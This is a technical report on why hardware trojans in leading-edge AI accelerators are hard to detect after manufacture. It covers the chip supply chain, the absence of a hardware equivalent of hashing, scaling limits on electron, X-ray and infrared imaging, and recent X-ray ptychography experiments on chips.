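# Why advanced chips are hard to verify after manufacture: the limits of imaging, comparison and sampling

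## What a leading-edge chip is and what its buyer would have to check

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon carrying microscopic electrical switches, called transistors, and the metal wires that join them. Downstream verification means checking a chip after it has left the factory, without having watched the factory make it. The checker wants to know that the chip contains the circuit its designer intended and nothing else. Armed forces, banks and makers of security devices have reasons to want this assurance, as would states that relied on chips to police an agreement on AI. Nobody has a practical way to verify this for the most advanced chips.

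Such buyers fear a hardware trojan, a deliberate and hidden change to the circuit. A trojan that gives someone secret access or control is a backdoor. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that no software update can remove a change in the silicon. A trojan may also lie dormant, so that the chip passes its functional tests and behaves normally until a particular condition triggers it.

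### From drawing to server

Most advanced chips begin at a design house, a firm that designs chips but owns no leading-edge factory. Its engineers describe the circuit's behaviour in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. Software translates the description into a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them. It builds the netlist from standard cells, small ready-made blocks such as logic gates, then finds a position for every cell and a route for every wire. The result is the layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually in a format called GDSII. Parts of the layout come from outside the design house, since the factory often supplies the library of standard cells and design houses buy larger blocks from other firms.

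The layout file then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Dorschel and colleagues attribute this division of labour to cost, because most design firms cannot afford the equipment and process knowledge for advanced manufacturing. The foundry turns the layout into masks, which are patterned plates used to print the chip with light, one layer at a time, onto a wafer, a disc of silicon with room for many copies of the chip. Between printings, other machines etch material away, deposit more, and implant impurities that set how the silicon conducts. A saw cuts the finished wafer into dies, each with one copy of the circuit. A packaging plant mounts the dies on a base that connects them to a circuit board. AI chips usually go through another large step, because the buyer receives a whole server or rack. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI accelerators, relies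 on Taiwanese server makers to build and ship the systems that hold its newest accelerators.

Control changes hands at each of these points. The design house has to trust that its file reaches the foundry intact, that nobody interferes with the masks or wafers, and that the process follows the layout. The buyer has to trust all of that and the delivery as well. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer who has edited chip masks, stresses the risks of delivery in bunnie studios' *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn’t Solve the Trust Problem*. Couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers can all reach a machine before its user does, as can an earlier customer who returns an altered product to the shop.

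### What is inside the package

The transistors sit at the bottom, in the surface of the silicon. Above them are more than a dozen layers of metal wiring, fine near the transistors and coarse near the top, with vertical connections called vias linking each layer to the next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), in discussing how long a scan would take, quotes a figure from the lithography company ASML of up to 100 layers for a modern chip. That figure presumably counts every patterned layer, not only the metal. The top layers tend to be regular grids that distribute power, so they are of little interest to an inspector, but they cover the layers the inspector needs to see.

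NVIDIA (2022) reports that the H100, an accelerator it announced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 mm² and is made with a version of the 4N process of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. A process node such as 4N is a generation of manufacturing technology, and the number in its name no longer equals the size of any one feature. The H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, which leaves each one, on average, a square roughly 100 nanometres on a side.

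The H100 is no longer the state of the art. NVIDIA's Rubin, now going into full production, has 336 billion transistors by NVIDIA's count, spread over two compute dies that are each as large as the printing equipment allows. The limit for a single die is 858 mm², according to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*. The trade-press article *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (HWCooling, 2026) gives the node as 3 nm and the area of each die as around 800 mm². If those figures are right, transistor density has doubled since the H100, and each transistor occupies, on average, a square about 70 nanometres on a side.

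Other current designs are similar in scale or larger. Microsoft's Maia 200 uses TSMC's N3 process (Dighe and Levin, 2026, *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*) and has 140 billion transistors, according to ServeTheHome (2026). Cerebras sells a whole wafer as one chip, with 4 trillion transistors on 46,225 mm², according to the company's *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*.

The buyer also receives more than the compute dies. Rubin's memory comes in stacks of twelve dies inside the same package. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* reports eight stack positions and a further 2.5 trillion transistors in the memory. That makes 96 memory dies, not counting the base die under each stack. A buyer who examined both compute dies completely would have covered about an eighth of the transistors in the package. Memory is easier to check than logic because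 it is repetitive, but it still needs checking, as does the rest of the rack. The Rubin platform, as NVIDIA first presented it, consists of six new chips, including a processor, network controllers and switches. Huang's rule is to verify entire systems, on the grounds that a sound processor protects nobody if the parts around it carry backdoors.

A trojan can be tiny by comparison. In *IRIS*, the slides for a 2024 talk, bunnie Huang estimates that a hypothetical trojan able to defeat a processor's memory protection would need between 10 and 100 logic cells. Even at a generous 30 transistors per cell, 100 cells come to 3,000 transistors, or about one in every hundred million of Rubin's.

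### Three questions that people run together

One question about a chip's trustworthiness is whether its design does only what its maker claims. In principle, a reviewer could answer this from the design alone, without seeing any silicon. If the designer has put a backdoor in the layout, or has bought in a block that contains one, even a perfect factory will reproduce it. Most research on physical inspection sets this possibility aside. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the layout is benign when it leaves the design house, which rules out disloyal employees, subverted design software and malicious bought-in blocks. Huang calls the problem "bad by design" and treats it as separate. He also distinguishes it from ordinary weakness to attack, because a chip that nobody has altered may still be easy to hack.

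To check whether the die matches the design, a checker needs an image of the die fine enough to show the circuit, and a reference to compare it with. The layout file is the natural reference because it also consists of shapes, but design firms guard their layouts as trade secrets, and few buyers will ever see one. It is harder to compare the die with the higher-level description, written in a hardware description language, because software translates and optimises that description several times before it becomes geometry, and the geometry has no labels. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to such a description as an open research problem.

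The last check is whether one die matches another. It requires no design file, only a reference chip believed to be free of changes, often called a golden chip. That belief is hard to justify, because a laboratory that takes a chip apart to confirm that it is unaltered destroys it. Even unaltered dies never measure exactly alike, because chips made to the same design have small physical and electrical differences, known as process variation. The checker therefore has to decide how much difference is suspicious.

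Manufacturers also introduce some differences between AI accelerators deliberately. The full H100 die has 144 processor blocks, but NVIDIA sells it with 132 or 114 of them in use, depending on the model. Microsoft builds spare compute tiles and memory into Maia 200 so that more of the chips are usable, and Cerebras similarly includes spare cores and wiring. Two legitimate copies of the same accelerator may therefore have different parts of the circuit switched on.

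### What stays open depends on whom the buyer distrusts

Take first a buyer who trusts the designer and the factory but not the people who carried the box. This buyer only needs to know that the chip in hand is one of those the factory sent out, and a good enough comparison with a reference chip collected at the factory door would settle it. Huang's 2024 talk assumes a situation much like this one, with two versions of a chip in circulation, one altered and one not. He sorts the possible alterations by what it costs to detect them:

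| Alteration | Cost of the tools that would detect it | Who looks for it now |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled or substituted goods | Under $1,000 | Routine |
| A whole block added to the chip | $1,000 to $10,000 | Industries that expect to be targets |
| Some 10 to 100 logic cells added | $10,000 to $100,000 | Academic researchers |
| Wiring edited in the masks, no cells added | Over $1 million, or new techniques | Perhaps only destructive analysis would do |

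These are round numbers from one engineer, bunnie, and his examples are simpler than an AI accelerator. Still, the cheaper attacks are not prohibitively expensive. He estimates that someone could add a block to a network chip, made on an older process of about 65 nm, for less than $300,000 up front.

If the foundry is the suspect, comparing chips with one another loses most of its value, because a change made in the masks appears on every die, including the reference chip. Comparison can still expose a foundry that alters only some of its output, but otherwise the buyer has to compare the die with the design. Even that may not be enough, because a foundry can alter a transistor's behaviour by changing its impurities, which leaves no obvious trace in an image of its shape. Dorschel and colleagues say that no practical defence exists against an unrestricted attacker of this kind. To make the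 problem tractable, they limit the attacker to swapping one standard cell for another from the same library. The limit is realistic, since one person with access to the files could make such a swap without anyone else at the foundry knowing. But a good detection rate in research of this type applies only to attackers who stay within the limits the study sets.

A buyer who distrusts the designer is in the worst position, because even an exact match between die and layout would show only that the factory copied the layout faithfully. The buyer would still have to work out what several hundred billion transistors do. The designer might also misstate a basic specification, such as the chip's speed. Baker and colleagues consider this possibility because some proposals for monitoring AI depend on knowing how much computation a chip can perform. A government that buys accelerators from a rival country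 may have to distrust the designer, factory and shipper, which leaves all three questions open.

### Why hardware has no hash

Software users face a similar problem and have largely solved it. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has more than 25 million lines of code, and hardly any of its users have read them. They rely on experts who have, and on a hash to connect the experts' work to their own copy. A hash is a short string computed from a file of any length, and even the slightest change to the file produces a completely different string. A reviewer publishes the hash of the version that passed review. The user computes the hash of the copy on the machine just before running it and compares the two. If independent parties can also rebuild the program from its source code and get the same hash, the user can trace the running program back to the code that was reviewed.

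Chips have no equivalent of a software hash check. A talk at the Chaos Computer Club's 2019 congress argued that publishing a hardware design lets people agree on what the designer meant, but doesn't link that design to a particular device. Part of the reason is that a hash needs a complete and exact reading of its input. A computer can read a file in moments and get the same bits every time, but reading a chip means imaging billions of buried features, which nobody can do quickly without damaging the chip. Even if someone could, process variation would make every reading slightly different, so an ordinary hash would reject every unaltered chip along with the altered ones.

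The buyer also cannot rely on the chip to verify itself. A chip may hold a secret key and use it to sign messages, which is good evidence that the key is present but no evidence about the circuits next to it. Huang similarly notes that because the hardware computes the hashes used to check software, malicious hardware could report the right hash for the wrong program.

This leaves the buyer dependent on checks that somebody made earlier, somewhere else. Computer scientists call the general weakness "time of check versus time of use", because an attacker may change a thing after it is checked and before it is used. *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2008) studied computers in which a security chip stores hashes of the installed code, and showed that an attacker with sufficient privileges could alter the code after the measurement. A software user can narrow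 the gap by hashing the code again immediately before use, but for hardware the gap covers the whole delivery. *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem* (Huang, 2020) compares checking hardware before delivery to checking a file's hash on the server and then downloading the file, since the check happens far from the place of use and under someone else's control. A tamper-evident seal can extend an earlier check to the time of use, but only for a chip that somebody has already examined and left in working order.

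Huang and his collaborators responded by designing a simpler device, a small one for private messages built around a programmable chip. The user can rearrange the chip's logic at random, so an attacker cannot know in advance which part of the silicon to alter. Giving up size and density to get this protection is sensible for a messaging device, but it is hard to see how the buyer of a Rubin could do the same, because that buyer is paying for the size and density that make the chip impossible to check.

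*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) sets the standard that an inspection method would have to meet to close the gap, which is to work on chips already fitted into finished products, without removing or destroying them. Each existing method falls short of this standard. Electron microscopes resolve nanometre-scale structures, but only after someone has stripped the chip down layer by layer. X-rays can show fine detail inside a chip, but so far they have needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, and finer detail takes longer to scan. Infrared light passes through silicon harmlessly, but infrared imaging is too coarse to show individual transistors. The remaining option is to destroy a few chips from each delivery and draw conclusions about the others without looking inside them.

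## Calculations: how imaging time and radiation dose grow as features shrink

An inspector is unlikely to notice a change to a chip that is much smaller than the width of one image pixel, d. Making d smaller increases the imaging time and radiation dose, and an inspector can estimate both increases before imaging by using arithmetic and some basic physics.

### Counting pixels

A square of side L contains (L/d)² pixels of width d, so halving d quadruples the number of pixels. A three-dimensional image is made of small cubes called voxels. A block of volume V contains V/d³ voxels of width d, so halving d multiplies their number by eight.

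A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a focused beam of electrons across a surface and records one pixel at a time, so the scan time is the number of pixels multiplied by the time the beam rests on each. An article in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis gives an example with two chips of 1 mm² each and a beam that rests for 2 microseconds per pixel. One chip belongs to the 14 nm node, where features can approach single-digit nanometres, so the example uses 1 nm pixels for the finest layer. By the article's estimate, this one layer would take a little over 29 days to image and would fill 1.25 terabytes at one byte per pixel.

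Multiplying the figures directly gives a somewhat smaller result. A millimetre is a million nanometres, so the layer has a trillion pixels, which take 23 days to image and fill 1 terabyte. The article does not explain the extra 25%. One plausible reason is that neighbouring images overlap so that software can stitch them together.

For the other chip, from the 130 nm node, the article assumes 25 nm pixels and arrives at 8 hours and 4.9 gigabytes. But at that pixel size, a square millimetre is 40,000 pixels wide and contains 1.6 billion pixels, which would take 53 minutes to image and fill 1.6 gigabytes. The published figures are also inconsistent with each other, since 4.9 billion pixels at 2 microseconds each would take less than three hours. The mistake understates the growth in imaging time. By the article's figures, the newer chip takes 87 times as long as the older one, but the correct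 ratio is 25², or 625.

A square millimetre is also a very small part of an AI accelerator. At 1 nm per pixel, an image of one layer of a Rubin compute die, which is around 800 mm², would contain 800 trillion pixels. A single microscope working at 2 microseconds per pixel would take 51 years to record them, and the images would fill 800 terabytes. The article's extra 25% raises the totals to 63 years and a petabyte.

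The upper wiring is coarse enough to image at 25 nm per pixel, which would take a month per layer for the same die. If 5 nm pixels were enough near the transistors, each layer there would take two years. Cutting the die into pieces and imaging them on several microscopes at once would divide the time by the number of microscopes. Microscopes with many beams also shorten the work. *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* (Du, Di and colleagues, 2021) quotes estimates from brain research that imaging a cubic millimetre of tissue would take eight to twelve years by conventional SEM, and conceivably less than one year with a multi-beam instrument.

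Even with many electron beams, the inspector has to strip the chip layer by layer, because electrons "don't travel far enough into the material", as the physicist Mirko Holler says in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. To keep the chip intact, the inspector needs radiation that goes deeper and has to record the whole depth at once. If the layers of interest are together 4 micrometres thick, an 800 mm² die contains 50 quadrillion voxels measuring 4 nm on a side, or 50 petabytes of data at one byte each.

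### Why finer X-ray images need so many more photons

X-rays can pass through many layers of wiring, and their wavelength is short enough to resolve a chip's features. Levi and Aeppli's team imaged processors with X-rays of wavelength 0.21 nm (*The Naked Chip*, 2022). Imaging is limited instead by the number of photons available.

Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that receives n of them on average will vary by about √n from one exposure to the next. This variation is called shot noise. Egerton and Nave (2026), in *Damage-limited resolution for X-ray and electron microscopy of organic specimens*, show how it limits the detail in an image. Suppose that N photons fall on each unit of area. A feature of width d then receives Nd² of them, with noise of about d√N. If the feature changes the count by a fraction C, known as the contrast, the signal is CNd², and the ratio of signal to noise is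 Cd√N. A common convention, the Rose criterion, requires a ratio of 5 for reliable detection. That gives, for a perfect detector that catches every photon,

N = 25 / (C²d²)

With constant contrast, the number of photons needed would rise as the inverse square of d. But a smaller feature is usually thinner as well as narrower, so it disturbs the X-rays less, and C shrinks in proportion to d. Writing C = kd gives

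N = 25 / (k²d⁴)

Halving d therefore takes 16 times as many photons per unit area. The radiation dose (the energy each kilogram of material absorbs, measured in grays) rises by the same factor.

Later work on X-ray imaging often takes this fourth-power law from *An assessment of the resolution limitation due to radiation-damage in x-ray diffraction*, by Howells, Beetz and colleagues. The paper derives the law by calculating how strongly a small cube scatters X-rays, and explains why it also holds in three dimensions. A three-dimensional scan combines views from many angles. Hegerl and Hoppe proved in 1976 that the inspector can divide a single full exposure among all the views, because every view contributes to the estimate of every voxel.

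Howells and colleagues tested the law on freeze-dried yeast. They recorded diffraction patterns, which X-rays form after scattering in a sample, at longer and longer exposures, and noted the finest detail that stood out from the noise each time. Most of their data fitted the fourth power, but some departed from it, with the lowest power at 3.1. Egerton and Nave's derivation agrees with the law, except for features that run through the specimen from top to bottom. The contrast of these features does not fall as they get narrower, so the inverse square applies. Few parts of a chip run all the way through, because a wire or via occupies only a layer or two.

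X-ray teams have imaged chips at resolutions of 19 nm and 4 nm. Going from 19 nm to 4 nm takes about 500 times as many photons per unit area under the fourth-power law, but only about 125 times as many if the true power is 3.1.

Imaging time also depends on how fast the source supplies photons. Du and colleagues calculated the exposure needed to image copper features in silicon at a resolution of 20 nm, and divided it by the beam strength then expected from upgraded synchrotrons in the United States. They concluded that imaging a millimetre-sized specimen might ultimately take about a minute. This assumes no dead time and requires detectors that record about a million frames per second. Actual scans have been far slower. Levi and Aeppli's team spent 60 hours imaging a piece of chip 40 micrometres wide at a resolution of 19 nm.

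The idealised rate is still useful as a rough upper bound on speed. An 800 mm² die presents 800 times as much area to the beam as a specimen one millimetre square, and the fourth-power law supplies the times for finer resolutions:

| Resolution | Photons per unit area, relative to 20 nm | Idealised time for an 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nm | 1 | 13 hours |
| 10 nm | 16 | 9 days |
| 4 nm | 625 | 11 months |
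| 2 nm | 10,000 | 15 years |

These times assume that the die absorbs about as much of the beam as Du and colleagues' specimen, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. At 20 nm, an inspector could trace much of the wiring but not the smallest structures of a leading-edge transistor. Imaging those structures would take months or years per die, even with a nearly perfect instrument at the beam strength Du and colleagues assumed.

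### Getting through the silicon and staying in focus

X-rays weaken as they cross a material, and the penetration depth is the distance over which their intensity falls to about 37% of its initial value. Levi and Aeppli give a penetration depth of around 30 micrometres for their beam and a width of 10 mm for the chip. A beam entering the chip edge-on would have to cross more than 300 penetration depths, so effectively no photons would come out.

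In laminography, researchers tilt the chip so that the beam crosses its thin dimension at a slant, then turn the chip to collect views from different directions. They combine this with ptychography, in which a computer reconstructs the image from many overlapping diffraction patterns instead of using a lens.

Even when the chip is tilted, the X-rays must pass through the silicon under the circuit. A die 0.3 mm thick is ten penetration depths, so only one photon in 22,000 would pass straight through, and fewer at a slant. The inspector can grind away most of the silicon, which alters the chip, or use higher-energy X-rays. Du and colleagues find that, as a rule of thumb, the best energy is the one at which the penetration depth equals the specimen's thickness. Higher-energy X-rays produce less contrast, and at higher energies a source of given brightness supplies fewer of the coherent photons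 (those whose waves stay in step) that ptychography needs. *Coherent X-ray Diffractive Imaging; applications and limitations* puts the combined penalty at the fourth power of the energy, so doubling the energy at the same brightness makes the scan take 16 times as long.

Sharper images also have a shallower depth of field, the range of depths over which one view stays in focus. It is about 5.4d²/λ, where d is now the resolution and λ the wavelength, so it shrinks with the square of the resolution. At Levi and Aeppli's wavelength, the depth of field is about 9 micrometres at 19 nm resolution and 0.4 micrometres at 4 nm. The piece of a 16 nm chip in *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* (2022) was 3.9 micrometres thick. The whole piece would be in focus at 19 nm resolution, but only about a tenth of it at 4 nm.

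Computation can largely overcome this problem. In a sample thicker than the depth of field, the X-rays spread and interfere inside it, so a view is no longer a simple shadow. A computer can model that process and work backwards from the recorded pattern. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports extending the depth of field at least tenfold in this way, from 0.4 micrometres to 4, roughly the thickness of the 16 nm piece. Du and colleagues add that the spreading carries information about depth, so the scan needs fewer angles.

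### A chip may keep its shape and stop working

How much radiation a chip can tolerate depends on whether the inspector cares about its shape or its function. Howells and colleagues expect the power of the X-ray source, rather than damage, to limit the imaging of hard materials. Egerton and Nave note that radiolysis, the chemical damage from ionisation that ruins biological specimens, does not occur in metals. A chip also contains insulators, but Du and colleagues think a specimen can tolerate about a billion grays, and they calculate that imaging copper in silicon at 20 nm requires a lower dose.

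That limit concerns the image. Transistors are damaged at much lower doses, because ionising radiation leaves electric charge trapped in their insulating layers. *Deep Neural Network-Driven Reliability Assessment Methodology for Total Ionizing Dose Effects* reports an experiment in which a 22 nm transistor became progressively harder to switch off as its X-ray dose was raised in steps to 2,500 grays. In *Total Ionizing Dose Effect Simulation Study on 130 nm CMOS Processor*, a simulated processor failed at 7,700 grays. Both doses are less than a hundred-thousandth of the billion grays that Du and colleagues allow. A scan that used a thousandth of that allowance would still deliver 400 times the highest dose in the 22 nm experiment.

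This is weak evidence about a 3 nm accelerator, because it comes from one transistor, which was powered at the time, and a simulation of an old design. Newer transistors may withstand more radiation. Still, an X-ray scan could stop a chip from working properly even if it leaves every wire in place. Anyone who proposes to use chips after scanning them would have to test for this damage. A brighter source would not reduce it, because it delivers the same dose in less time.

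### Infrared light cannot separate the transistors

Infrared photons carry too little energy to ionise anything in the chip, but their long wavelength limits the detail they can resolve. Silicon is opaque to visible light and, according to Huang, becomes transparent at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nm. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) gives the smallest separation an ordinary lens can resolve as about 0.61λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air the numerical aperture stays below 1, so light of 1,050 nm cannot separate details closer together than about 640 nm.

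An inspector can resolve smaller features by pressing a small dome of silicon, called a solid immersion lens, against the back of the chip. Light's wavelength is shorter inside silicon by a factor of the refractive index n, about 3.5. The best achievable resolution is then about λ/2n (*Resolution enhancement in quantitative phase microscopy*, 2025), or about 150 nm at this wavelength. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates* cites results of 100 to 150 nm with such lenses.

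At Rubin's average of one transistor per 70 nm square, a spot 150 nm wide covers four or five transistors, and a 640 nm spot covers more than 80. In Huang's simple set-up, whose limit is about 1.13 micrometres per pixel, a single pixel would cover about 260 transistors. The actual problem is worse, because a transistor has parts much smaller than the space it occupies.

Stronger lamps, longer exposures and extra microscopes do not improve this limit. Shorter wavelengths would, but the silicon blocks them unless it is ground very thin. A blurred image might still show that a patch has changed, though not how, because the brightness of a patch depends partly on the circuits in it.

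### What better machines and knowledge of the layout could change

Several electron microscopes can image different pieces of a dismantled die at once, but an intact chip can be in only one X-ray beam at a time, so the speed of scanning it depends mostly on the strength of the beam. Beams are improving quickly. The Swiss Light Source, the synchrotron that Levi and Aeppli's team used, has finished an upgrade that provides up to 100 times as many coherent photons. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach*, the upgrade could in principle let users scan 100 times faster, or scan 100 times the volume in the same time.

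Under the fourth-power law, 100 times as many photons improve resolution only about threefold in the same imaging time. Levi and Aeppli hope that better synchrotrons and X-ray optics will one day multiply the flux by 10,000, which they expect to give 2 nm resolution in less time than their 19 nm image took. This fits the law, since going from 19 nm to 2 nm takes about 8,100 times as many photons. X-ray free-electron lasers are even brighter, but Du and colleagues rule them out because a single pulse can burn away the specimen.

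Few inspectors have ready access to a synchrotron. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026) describes a laboratory instrument with a larger detector that greatly shortens a scan that used to take about 240 hours. But the paper also states that synchrotrons will always be faster and produce sharper images, and that chipmakers have no great option for rapid, non-destructive in-house imaging at resolutions below 500 nm.

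Prior knowledge of a chip's structure can reduce both imaging time and radiation dose. Chips consist of flat layers and repeat standard cells many times, so much of what a scan records is predictable. Aidukas and colleagues, who say that X-ray methods lack the throughput for large-scale chip inspection, propose using the layered structure to collect less data. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) applies machine learning to a scan of a 16 nm chip. A tilted scan misses some viewing directions, so its reconstruction is ambiguous in depth however densely it samples the others. Learned patterns can help fill these gaps.

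Filling gaps in an image is risky when the aim is to find a trojan. Du and colleagues suggest that software could learn a specimen's textures and use them to fill in regions with little data, and they expect this to work particularly well for chips. They also warn that in brain tissue it might invent connections between cells that merely lie close together. In a chip, the greater worry is that the software could hide a real feature, because filling gaps with what such chips usually contain will tend to replace a circuit cell that does not belong with an ordinary one.

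A safer way to use prior knowledge is to predict from the layout file how each patch of the die should look, then collect just enough photons to tell whether the patch matches. Distinguishing between two known cells should take fewer photons than imaging an unknown one. But the inspector needs the layout file and still has to expose every patch where a trojan could sit. The dose for each patch depends on the smallest change the inspector needs to detect.

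## X-ray experiments on intact and nearly intact chips

Researchers have used X-rays to image the wiring and transistors inside modern chips, but their sharpest scans have covered regions narrower than a human hair. Most of this work comes from a team, including Levi and Aeppli, at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and the University of Southern California. The team has published its scan times, which make it possible to estimate how long real equipment would take to scan a whole AI accelerator.

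### Making an image without a lens

Existing X-ray lenses cannot resolve a chip's smallest features, so ptychography computes the image from diffraction patterns instead. A lens in front of the chip only narrows the beam to a small spot. The chip moves through this spot in steps shorter than the spot's width, so neighbouring illuminated areas overlap. At each position, a detector several metres behind the chip records a diffraction pattern.

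The detector measures the brightness of the X-rays but not their phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle. Many different structures could produce the same brightness pattern, so a single pattern is not enough to recover the structure. Levi and Aeppli explain how ptychography solves this with the example of a slit and two tiny objects. On its own, the pair of objects produces the same diffraction pattern wherever it sits in the beam. When the pair is inside the slit, its pattern interferes with the slit's, and the combined pattern changes if the pair moves. In ptychography, the edge of the X-ray spot acts as the slit. Each feature of the chip appears in several overlapping spots, and a computer searches for a structure that fits all the recorded patterns at once.

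According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming*, the resolution depends on the range of scattering angles the detector covers, the noise in the patterns, and how accurately the instrument positions the sample. It does not depend on spot width or step length.

One pass over the grid gives a flat view with all the chip's layers on top of one another. To get a three-dimensional image, the instrument repeats the pass at hundreds or thousands of angles, and a computer combines the views, as in a hospital CT scan. In tomography, the sample rotates around an axis at right angles to the beam, which suits a thin pillar. For a flat chip, the team uses laminography, which tilts the axis. The beam meets the chip at 61 degrees from the perpendicular, according to USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), so it passes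 through about twice the chip's thickness in every view.

Tilting leaves a gap in the information about depth. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2019), in *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*, filled part of it using assumptions about the chip's materials and a preference for images with few abrupt changes. Their image was still less sharp vertically than horizontally.

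### Pillars cut from two commercial chips

For an experiment published in 2017, researchers bought an Intel Pentium G3260, a processor made on a 22 nm process, from a shop for about $50. They removed the packaging and cut out a pillar 10 micrometres wide, narrow enough for X-rays to cross in any direction. The resulting paper, *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, reports a resolution of 14.6 nm. *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy for Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe, 2021) explains that such figures are half-periods. A resolution of 15 nm therefore means telling apart lines 15 nm wide with 15 nm gaps between them.

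The image showed copper wires about 45 nm wide and transistors 34 nm high. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *3-D X-ray imaging makes the finest details of a computer chip visible*, the set-up could not examine an entire chip. The team did not have Intel's design, so it could follow the wires but not check them against a layout. Holler and colleagues later recorded 914 views of a pillar of the same width from a 16 nm chip, at 90 seconds each, or about 23 hours in total.

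The team then struggled for several years to improve on 15 nm. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute, the first clue came when the researchers shortened the exposures and the diffraction patterns became sharper. The X-ray beam was wobbling slightly, which blurred long exposures. Short exposures avoided the blur but caught too few photons.

Burst ptychography replaces the long exposure at each position with many short ones. Software works out where the beam was during each exposure, then adds together the exposures that share a beam position. The result has the brightness of a long exposure without most of the blur. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2024) reports a resolution of 4 nm on a commercial chip from the 7 nm node, fine enough to study individual transistors. The instrument recorded 14,000 resolution elements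 per second, a 170-fold improvement in speed.

Physics Today (2024) gives the collection time as 40 hours. At 14,000 elements per second, the scan would cover about 2 billion elements, each 4 nm on a side, or roughly 130 cubic micrometres. A cube of that volume is only 5 micrometres wide. Its top face would cover about 2,500 transistors at the density the Paul Scherrer Institute quotes for advanced chips, which is 100 million per square millimetre. The experiment also used tomography, which requires an isolated sample. The best X-ray resolution achieved on a chip therefore comes from a tiny piece, and an inspector could not match it on a chip that had to stay whole.

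### The 2019 scan of a 16 nm chip

With laminography, Holler and colleagues no longer had to cut out a pillar. They took a chip 2.5 mm on a side, made on a 16 nm process, and polished the silicon beneath its circuits down to 20 micrometres. They first scanned a square 0.3 mm wide at a resolution of 500 nm, which took 30 hours. They then scanned a circle 40 micrometres across at 19 nm, which took 60 hours. The finer scan combined 2,872 views, each built from 485 diffraction patterns, and showed every wiring layer.

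*Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) also tested whether such an image could reveal a difference between a chip and its design. The team replaced a small part of the lowest wiring layer in the layout file with a fake pattern. Software then compared the file with the X-ray image and found the mismatch. It could detect both wrong patterns and missing metal.

This is good evidence that an inspector with the layout file could find a patch of altered wiring if the patch lies inside the scanned area. It is weaker evidence about trojans, because the team altered the file rather than the chip and chose a more conspicuous change than swapping one standard cell for a similar one. Images of a transistor's shape also miss changes to its impurities. Holler and colleagues suggest that the same microscope could detect the impurities through X-ray fluorescence, the characteristic X-rays that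 each element emits when the beam strikes it, but they do not report testing this on altered transistors.

Real chips also differ from their layout files for innocent reasons. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (2023), Levine, Alpert and colleagues at NIST, the US measurement agency, imaged a 130 nm chip and compared the result with the design. They saw a regular grid of metal squares, each about 0.7 micrometres wide, that was not in the design file. The foundry had added the squares to keep the density of metal even, which reduces stress and makes each layer easier to polish flat. To confirm that a chip contains the intended circuit and nothing else, an inspector would therefore need a record of the foundry's additions as well as the designer's file, and would have to trust that record or check each addition.

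The same group's software favoured smooth images over ones that alternate quickly between metal and insulator, so it merged some neighbouring vias that are separate on the chip. The researchers could recognise the error because they had the design. An inspector without the design might report a connection that does not exist.

### A tabletop instrument and a faster scan

NIST's laboratory instrument is an adapted electron microscope. Its beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip and produces X-rays from a spot about 100 nm wide. The X-rays spread out as they pass through the circuit and cast its shadow on a detector about 25 centimetres away. Because the spot is only about 10 micrometres from the circuit, the shadow is magnified around 25,000 times.

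The first version took 20 days to collect data on 100 square micrometres. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of the same kind of chip in just over 10 hours, with a resolution of 75 to 80 nm. They calculate that less than two hours of data would have given a comparable image. The chip's narrowest wires are 160 nm wide, so the image resolved them easily, but wires on a leading-edge chip are several times narrower.

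The preparation was more drastic than in the 2019 synchrotron experiment. It removed the upper wiring from NIST's sample and thinned the silicon to 8.6 micrometres. Six circuit layers remained above the silicon, with a combined thickness of 3.3 micrometres. The instrument lets a laboratory study part of a chip without waiting for time at a synchrotron, but a chip prepared this way cannot go back into a server.

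Recording a wider area in each exposure also saves time. In near-field ptychography, the sample sits in a spreading beam and the detector records an enlarged interference pattern from a much larger region, so each view needs only a handful of exposures instead of hundreds. Holler and colleagues used this approach for their overview scan in 2019. In *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography*, Wirtensohn, Flenner and colleagues (2026) sped it up by rotating the sample continuously. Earlier instruments stopped at every angle and moved the sample sideways several times before the next turn. The new one completes a full rotation between sideways moves, which cut the time lost to motors from 3 hours 20 minutes to 18 minutes.

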